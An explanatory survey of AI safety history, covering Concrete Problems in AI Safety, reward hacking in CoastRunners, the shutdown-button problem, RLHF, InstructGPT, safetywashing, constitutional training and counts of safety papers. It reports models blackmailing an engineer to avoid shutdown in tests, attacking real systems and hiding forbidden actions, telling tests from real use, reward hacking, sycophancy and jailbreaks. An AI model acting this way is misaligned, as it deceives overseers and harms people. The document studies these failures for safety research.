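The first is avoiding side effects. If the robot gets a reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase is in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for everything else in the room that the robot might break. Weld and Etzioni's lists of harms had the same problem. A more general remedy is to penalise any change from the room's starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing the room. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, although doing nothing is not safe for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also consider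 penalising the robot for having too much influence. The usual measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores one bit, the same as a light switch. The penalty could also give the robot a reason to smash the vase now, because doing so would remove the option of smashing it later.

Reward hacking is the second problem. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for cleaning up can make messes to clean. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach because good cleaning uses a lot of it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

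The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because nobody has time to inspect everything a robot does over a long course of training. A person could tell the robot to throw away a stray sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but could not supervise every such choice. Amodei and colleagues suggest letting the system see its true reward only some of the time and learn signs of it that are easier to check. The robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts what a careful inspection would conclude, and that visible dirt predicts the answer. It would gain nothing by sweeping dirt under the rug, since the room would look clean while the owner's real opinion got worse. As a first experiment they propose the standard exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts. They mention that a good method would probably help reinforcement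 learning (training by reward and penalty) whatever its value for safety, which gave researchers with no interest in safety a reason to work on it.

Safe exploration concerns learning by trial and error when some errors are irreversible. A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can often write a fixed rule to prevent a disaster, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

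The last problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is distributional shift, which occurs when a system meets conditions that its training did not cover. What a cleaning robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Some of its authors had built speech recognisers and had seen that a system trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet is often just as confident of its answers. The paper therefore asks for systems that usually do well in new conditions and can tell when they are doing badly.

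Amodei and colleagues deliberately left extinction, the best-known part of the subject, out of their five problems. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so can lead to speculation without precision. They supported research on privacy, fairness, attacks by outsiders, deliberate misuse and economic effects, but considered these topics separate. They also left out transparency, meaning how anyone can understand what a complicated system is doing, which later became a large part of safety research under the name of interpretability. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

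*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had closer ties to the older community than its tone suggests. Paul Christiano, one of its six authors, worked on it with a Future of Life Institute grant. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had met MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy. Karnofsky (2016), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, describes four of the six authors as friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, which he led. Krueger gave detailed comments on the paper, according to its acknowledgements. These ties fit Krueger's view that people worried about extinction broadened the term "AI safety" to make it respectable, though the paper gives a different reason, that work on practical problems was likely to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

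### How wrong goals became reward hacking

Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine doing what it was told in a way that nobody wanted. His examples involved a superintelligence, so no one could test them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, examined what causes the same gap between the written goal and the intended one in ordinary systems. One cause is that a robot can't observe the cleanliness of an office directly and must rely on its camera. Another is that a measure that tracks success in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system pushes hard on it. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. The reward is also always a number in some physical device, which a capable enough system could tamper with. Engineers can look for each of these causes in programs that already exist.

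An example appeared within six months. OpenAI was training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The company assumed that a high score meant a good race. One program, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

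DeepMind (2020) later explained the CoastRunners case as a fault in reward shaping, which means giving a learner small rewards along the way because the final one is too rare to learn from. Shaping is safe if the small rewards depend only on the boat's position and cancel out when it returns to where it started. For example, if the boat earns 40 points for getting 40 metres closer to the finish and loses 40 for drifting back, a full circle earns nothing. The game's targets instead gave points on every lap of the lagoon, so circling was the best way to score.

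The boat example supports only part of Bostrom's argument. The program met its goal in a way its designers did not intend, and it did so because it had learned the task well. But anyone watching the screen could see the fault, and the program had no means of stopping OpenAI from changing the reward, so the example is not evidence that a system with a bad goal would resist correction.

Choosing a reward is still hard enough to be a research topic. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), several of them at Sony AI, used large AI models to search for suitable reward functions for another racing game, Gran Turismo 7, based on a written description of the driving they wanted. They present this as a way to build better game-playing agents, and their abstract doesn't mention the problem's history in AI safety.

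### Teams, principles and workshops

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under Russell. Researchers there revisited the shutdown button problem, this time assuming that the machine is unsure what people want. Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case it is and will press the button in the bad one, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the button alone, a result that the designers of MIRI's hypothetical system could not get just by choosing a value for shutdown. The gain comes entirely from the robot's doubt. The robot may do better by ignoring the owner if it becomes certain, or if the owner often judges badly.

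DeepMind formed a technical safety team in the same period. In November 2017 its researchers released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny game boards that each test one safety problem. On one board, an agent has to get from one place to another without changing the board in a way it can't undo. The agent sees a reward, while a separate hidden score records whether it behaved as intended. DeepMind tested two standard learning algorithms, and both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed the tests in which that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling the problem. The result is weak evidence of how large systems behave, but anyone could now test a new method on the same boards.

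In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had also met. The participants agreed on 23 principles, which several thousand AI researchers signed. This time the participants included existential risks in the text, and called for planning and mitigation in proportion to the risks' expected impact. By Belfield's count, other groups then published over a dozen more sets of principles. Signing required nothing further of the researchers, and the principles gave no one the power to enforce them.

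Many researchers still did not want to discuss long-term issues. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. In a podcast with Amodei and Seth Baum, she said that speakers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues (Conn, 2016). Krueger recalls that people started to respond more politely to his concerns that year. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult whose beliefs it was kinder not to discuss. Bengio recalls that he had gone from nearly dismissing the problem to thinking it was good for a few people to work on it. Conn and Krueger both cared about the long-term risk and may have noticed resistance more than others would. But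 both describe researchers who accepted safety as a topic without accepting the long-term risk as a reason to study it.

Krueger also dates the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference to 2016. By 2021 such workshops were a regular fixture at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), though the field had no conference of its own. Workshops are weak evidence that safety had become part of mainstream research, because their organisers choose the papers and other attendees can stay away. It is stronger evidence that some of the five problems reached the main programme. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which appeared at NeurIPS, addresses the problem of the vase. Its method gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards, and breaking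 the vase makes some of those tasks impossible.

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors drew up a new list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Two of the co-authors, John Schulman and Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list. The new list has four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the wider systems in which people use AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the new list's view of safety as broader because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. The 2021 list also covers some topics that the 2016 paper had set aside, such as using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

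### Whether the work would carry over

*Concrete Problems* depends on the hope that research on present systems will help with later, more dangerous ones. MIRI relied on the same hope in 2016, when it began a project on the assumption that future general AI might plausibly share many qualities with the machine learning of the day. In 2018 Jon Gauthier, a machine-learning researcher who had just attended a workshop on AI safety, argued that this hope might be misplaced because the technology could change.

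Gauthier used horses as his example. New York had more than 100,000 of them in the 1890s, and their waste was a growing threat to public health. A sensible planner would have worked on better ways of clearing it away. Then the car made that problem irrelevant and brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, for which no one had prepared. Cars also ran people down, as runaway horses had, but the methods for stopping a horse did not lead to the airbag. Gauthier thought that safety researchers might likewise be studying the wrong problems, or finding solutions that would work only for the systems of 2018. He accepted that the most philosophical work might survive a change of technology, but *Concrete Problems* had won its audience by moving away from philosophy.

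Language models are very different from the game-playing programs that safety researchers were studying in 2016, so they provide a partial test of whether the earlier findings carry over. Reward hacking did, judging by the SpecBench study, whose coding agents had a full written specification. The CoastRunners program could not read, so researchers could not have run that experiment on it. Researchers can now give a system an instruction in ordinary words, check that it can explain what the instruction is for, and see whether it acts accordingly. They can therefore use experiments to study the old disagreement between Hibbard and Yudkowsky about whether a machine clever enough to understand its makers would do what they meant.

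In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested planting deliberate weaknesses as trip wires to catch a system that tries to cheat, but warned that a capable enough system might recognize them. That warning has also held up. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

The solutions have a more mixed record. The idea behind scalable oversight, learning from limited human judgement, led to a 2017 paper on human feedback by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which in turn led to today's chatbots. Penalties for side effects have been harder to apply to language models. They compare the state of a room before and after the system acts, and it isn't obvious what to compare when a model's only action is to write a paragraph of advice.

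So the objection was too pessimistic about the problems and partly right about the solutions so far. But the change from game-playing systems to language models was smaller than the change from horses to cars. Language models still rely on several of the assumptions that Gauthier thought likely to be obsolete within decades. Developers still train a model by making many small adjustments to its parameters, and they do most of this before they release it.

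## Human feedback training: a safety method that became standard practice

In human feedback training, formally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017, partly because they worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. RLHF is now a routine step in building AI assistants. It is the clearest case of ordinary developers using a safety method, although they also had a commercial reason to adopt it.

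Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) opened *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with tasks such as scrambling an egg, where people can easily judge the result but a suitable reward is hard to write. They cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*, which two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had helped to write. They also listed ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and described their contribution as making the idea work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. The method therefore came partly from mainstream machine learning, which may be one reason the mainstream took it up so readily.

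### How the method works

People first pick the better of two outputs. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people compare outputs much more consistently than they score them.

Developers then fit a reward model, a network that reads an output and returns a single number, r. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts which output a person will choose:

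P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

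For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen and the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's score relative to A's. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that no person has seen, which makes the method practical.

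Finally, developers train the main model to produce outputs with high scores. This invites reward hacking, because the reward model only imitates human judgement and the main model may discover outputs that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For a prompt x and an answer y, the main model learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β × ln(new probability of y / starting probability of y)

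where β sets how much drift costs. Suppose β is 0.1. An ordinary answer scores 2, and training has made it 20 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, which leaves 1.7. A bizarre answer scores 2.5, but the starting model almost never gave it, and the new model would have to make it a million times as likely. That costs 1.4 and leaves only 1.1, so the ordinary answer wins. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which people trained the reward model. It does nothing about mistakes in the people's own judgement. If raters like flattery and the starting model already flatters fairly often, the model can flatter more at little cost.

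### Backflips and summaries

In the 2017 experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. After 700 comparisons, programs did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as programs that could see the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing.

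The best-known result is a simulated robot called Hopper that learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for a good one. Members of the team made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and not updating the reward model afterwards. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and nobody was comparing the new behaviour that emerged in training. People therefore need to keep giving feedback as the system changes. This was cheap at the time, as the team estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage.

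In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to those the posters had written, and a model trained on feedback beat one about ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. But if the researchers trained too hard against the reward model, its scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less. The researchers themselves agreed on the better summary only about 73% of the time, which limited how closely any reward model could match human judgments.

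### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues on OpenAI's alignment team extended the method from single tasks to a general product. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was a quick way to collect data for the reward model. The team then trained the main model on 31,000 prompts from customers and called the result InstructGPT.

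Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. New contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computation that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, extra money was better spent on alignment than on building a larger model.

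The safety results were less impressive, and they show that people's preference for a model's answers is poor evidence that the model is safe. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but did no better without that request, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text. It was also no less biased. On a standard test, the small model that people preferred to the much larger one was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size without the feedback training.

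During training, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first, even if a request was potentially harmful. Contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Partly as a result, InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, which the team called perhaps its greatest limitation. It also accepted silly premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there were many theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The team suspected that the model hedged too partly because they had told contractors to reward humility.

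### Why it spread

Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up to make a model better aligned. InstructGPT initially had one because human feedback training made it worse at reading comprehension and translating French. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted, and that low-tax techniques were needed so that companies would have no incentive to leave future models unaligned.

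Human feedback training not only had a low alignment tax but also produced a model that customers wanted. More than half of their prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no correct answer to check against, so human preferences gave developers a training signal they could not easily get elsewhere. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, which gave competitors an obvious reason to copy its training. Companies would have much less reason to adopt a method that only prevented rare disasters, because users would not notice its benefits on an ordinary day.

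### Did it make AI safer?

Human feedback training is arguably a safety success because it addresses Wiener's and Bostrom's problem of stating the right goal in advance. Developers can now train a system on people's case-by-case judgements instead, and the system will usually do roughly what an ordinary request means. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that several proposals for supervising systems more capable than people build on the method. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned", although he remains very worried about future ones.

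Critics of human feedback training argue that safety researchers solved a commercial problem for the companies they feared were moving too fast. Christiano responded in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and a long argument followed in the comments. One critic thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic attributed most of this to human feedback training, which they saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

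That last claim was too strong. OpenAI had released other models in between, including one that it trained to imitate highly rated outputs, without using a reward model for reinforcement learning. OpenAI did use a reward model to train that model's successor, which it released a few days before ChatGPT. A fair test would compare those two models, though their underlying data may also have differed. Another commenter thought the excitement came mainly from a free and convenient chat window. The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". But the critic was relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback training.

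Christiano argued in defence that the method was not yet very important commercially, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. A reply in the same discussion names John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done this or something equally good without prompting from safety researchers. Critics noticed that if others would have built the method anyway, safety researchers deserve less blame for its commercial effects but also less credit for its benefits. The answer was that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, which is true, but this applies to the harm as well as the benefits.

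The two sides also disagreed about how large the harm was. A reply to the critic estimated that $10 billion was 2–5% of all AI investment that year, and guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought that a dollar invested in general-purpose AI might matter three to five times as much as the average dollar. Nobody had measured any of these quantities. If the figures are roughly right, people who sounded far apart might have been arguing about a delay of weeks or months. The figures leave out the people ChatGPT drew into the field, an effect that one participant considered more important.

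Christiano did not think progress in human feedback training was automatically progress in alignment. He expected simple versions to fail in two situations that do not arise when a contractor compares two summaries of a Reddit post. In one, people cannot evaluate the system's actions. In the other, the system behaves well until it can cause trouble too quickly for anyone to correct.

### Safetywashing

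When a method makes models both better behaved and more useful, a company can present an ordinary improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, using the weighted sum that best captured how the models differed. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score means a safer model, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

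| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that a judge model likes | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against another chatbot | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
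| Resisting prompts written to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, including the two that measure alignment with human preferences. A developer could raise those scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues also accuse Google DeepMind of reporting, as a safety result, scores on bias test questions that contained enough information to settle the answer. The test's creators had included those questions only as a contrast to the ambiguous ones that measure bias.

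A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer to consult, whether it improved through size or through special training. Ren and colleagues conclude more narrowly that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. They also found negative correlations, which show that some dangers grow with ability. The trend in sycophancy was almost the same among base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, so the result is not evidence that human feedback training caused the trend.

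To find out whether a particular method works, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, because comparing different models cannot show this. Ouyang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they found that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3. Ren and colleagues agree with this reasoning but doubt that researchers and companies will keep following it once a benchmark becomes popular.

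More recent work shows that safety scores can improve without a matching rise in ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures, still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and the agents did not have to discover failures nobody had thought to measure or judge answers people could not check.

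### Training on written principles

Human comparisons record which answer a person preferred but not why. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, published a method called Constitutional AI in December 2022 that puts the reasons in writing, as a list of principles called the constitution. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and writes a better answer. Developers train it to imitate the improved answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and developers fit a reward model to these choices much as they would to human ones. In the original version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while the model supplied those for harmlessness.

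This saves a great deal of human labour, and outsiders can read the principles and object to them, which they can't do with thousands of contractors' choices. However, the feedback depends on how the model interprets the principles, so a model with a poor understanding of "harm" will give poor feedback about it.

Developers have since begun to teach the principles more directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents discussing the principles the models should follow, then gave them the usual alignment training on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This is useful because any set of good examples fits more than one explanation. A model that declines to cheat might have learned that cheating is wrong,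 or only to decline in situations that resemble its training, and the documents influence which of these it learns.

### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributed this behavior in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of human feedback data from ordinary chats, in which the model never used tools such as email. Human feedback training had become standard practice when the products were chatbots. The chat data had been enough for that use, but it did not prepare the models to act as agents.

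Kutasov and colleagues found that training the model on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas worked much better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. About 10,000 examples without these explanations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the reward model from Anthropic's human feedback training worked even worse, because the reward model was poor at evaluating such situations. Examples with explanations reduced the rate to about 3%, and roughly tripling the amount of this data reduced it to about 1%.

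They then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the assistant was never tempted itself. These examples worked as well as the largest earlier set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

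The broader audit is the most important part of this evidence, because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score without fixing the problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older and smaller models. These had finished their initial training before the blackmail test became public, so that training could not have included information about it. The researchers warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if its other training encouraged it, and that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

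Anthropic's own researchers were still dissatisfied at the end of the year. Jack Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) also reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the May results, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but it means the better kinds had not solved the problem in practice. Lindsey's team has moved much of its effort from long-term research on how models work to finding the causes of such incidents and detecting misbehaviour from a model's internal activity. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing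 it down, so people learn less by reading what they write.

OpenAI has also come to rely less on specific instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI made a major revision to it on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops much of the old guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and adds advice on using context to work out what people want. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries that users and developers cannot override.

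The change may be smaller than the announcement suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in a hard case. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not yet fully follow the new version. OpenAI also said it is exploring new training methods to help models apply the principles.

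## How much published AI research is about safety

One safety method can become widely used without the rest of safety research doing so, so several groups have counted papers to measure safety's share of the field's work. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of those at the main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 under a narrow definition, but the share barely changed under a broad one.

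The raw number of papers on a subject is a poor guide to its share of AI research because the field has grown so fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A subject whose share stayed the same would have had about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014.

### Two counts at the conferences

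A tracker released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. Its makers used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class is for work on the most capable models and on misalignment, so it excludes ordinary improvements in reliability.

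| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, because the conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers and safety's share of them rose 25-fold. The 4.4 understates the conferences' growth, since the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS and so covers two conferences, compared with three in 2019. In 2025, when all three took place, there were 83 times as many safety papers as in 2019, because the conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers and safety's share rose 18-fold. Leaving out NeurIPS probably makes little difference to the 8.3% share for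 2026, since safety's share is similar at all three conferences.

These multiples depend on a baseline of nine papers from 2019. If the language model had missed another nine that year, the 25-fold rise would shrink to about 12-fold. The percentages for recent years are more reliable. By 2026, about one in twelve accepted papers was about safety.

The tracker's makers also searched the papers' front pages and acknowledgements for known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They found a connection for five of the nine safety papers in 2019 (56%), but for only 150 of the 954 they could check in 2026 (16%). The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations, too few to explain the fall, though the 2019 sample is tiny. Most safety papers at these conferences now come from people with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations, as one would expect if the mainstream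 were absorbing the subject. Open Philanthropy is still the largest charitable funder, credited in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the next largest.

Silva and Oduro published a second count in November 2026, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three, AAAI, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model first sorted all the papers, keeping doubtful cases. It then rechecked those it had kept and dropped any in which safety was only a minor point, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Safety rose from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025.

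The two counts are close for 2025, at 6.1% and 6.4%, but they are not independent. They share three conferences, and both used DeepSeek models to sort titles and abstracts into nearly identical classes. If those models systematically misclassify safety research, both counts will be wrong in the same way.

Silva and Oduro checked their results with a model from another developer. The two models' results agreed on 98% of papers in the first sorting, after the sample was weighted to match the whole collection. They agreed on 85% when the question was whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper, though some of that agreement would have happened by chance because most papers passed. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and found that the study's model was wrong in 18 of 30 cases from the first sorting, each time because it had kept a paper it should have dropped. On the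 question of main aims, the researcher found it right in 29 of 34 cases. Such errors could make the level a little too high or low, but they would have to get steadily worse over time to produce the trend, and the counts before and after the second reading rise together.

The choice of definition matters much more. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of co-authorship, had classed as safety. Only 27% counted as safety under Silva and Oduro's rules, and most of the others counted as reliability or general machine learning.

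### What the safety papers study

The growth also changed the subject. Multiplying Silva and Oduro's percentages by their yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers:

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding models, mainly interpretability | 56% (19 papers) | 33% (417) |
| Attacking, defending, restricting and testing models | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations | 18% (6) | 0.6% (8) |

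Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on how an idealised goal-seeking system would reason, such as MIRI's work on the shutdown problem. There were about as many papers on it in 2025 as in 2020, but the rest of the field grew, so only its share "almost disappeared", as Silva and Oduro put it. These conferences never published much of it. Soares and colleagues, for example, presented their shutdown button paper at a workshop, and Silva and Oduro excluded workshops.

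Interpretability research grew about twentyfold, but work on chatbots grew faster. Interpretability had the most papers over the six years, with 761, followed by red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails) with 422 and alignment training with 398. These three topics make up 72% of the safety papers.

In the conference tracker, by contrast, adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. The tracker counted only a few dozen safety papers a year in those early years, so a handful of borderline classifications can change the ranking of subjects. The 2020 column of the table is therefore much less reliable than the 2025 column.

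Both counts found very little on the dangers that worried the field's founders most. Silva and Oduro counted 28 papers on four related topics: deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risk, and ways of controlling a model that may be working against its operators. The tracker has 101 on the same four, or 4% of its safety papers. Silva and Oduro treat their 28 as the field's whole output on catastrophic risk, which is too strict, because researchers may study other topics, such as interpretability, in order to catch deceptive models. Much work on the four topics also appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts, which neither count covers.

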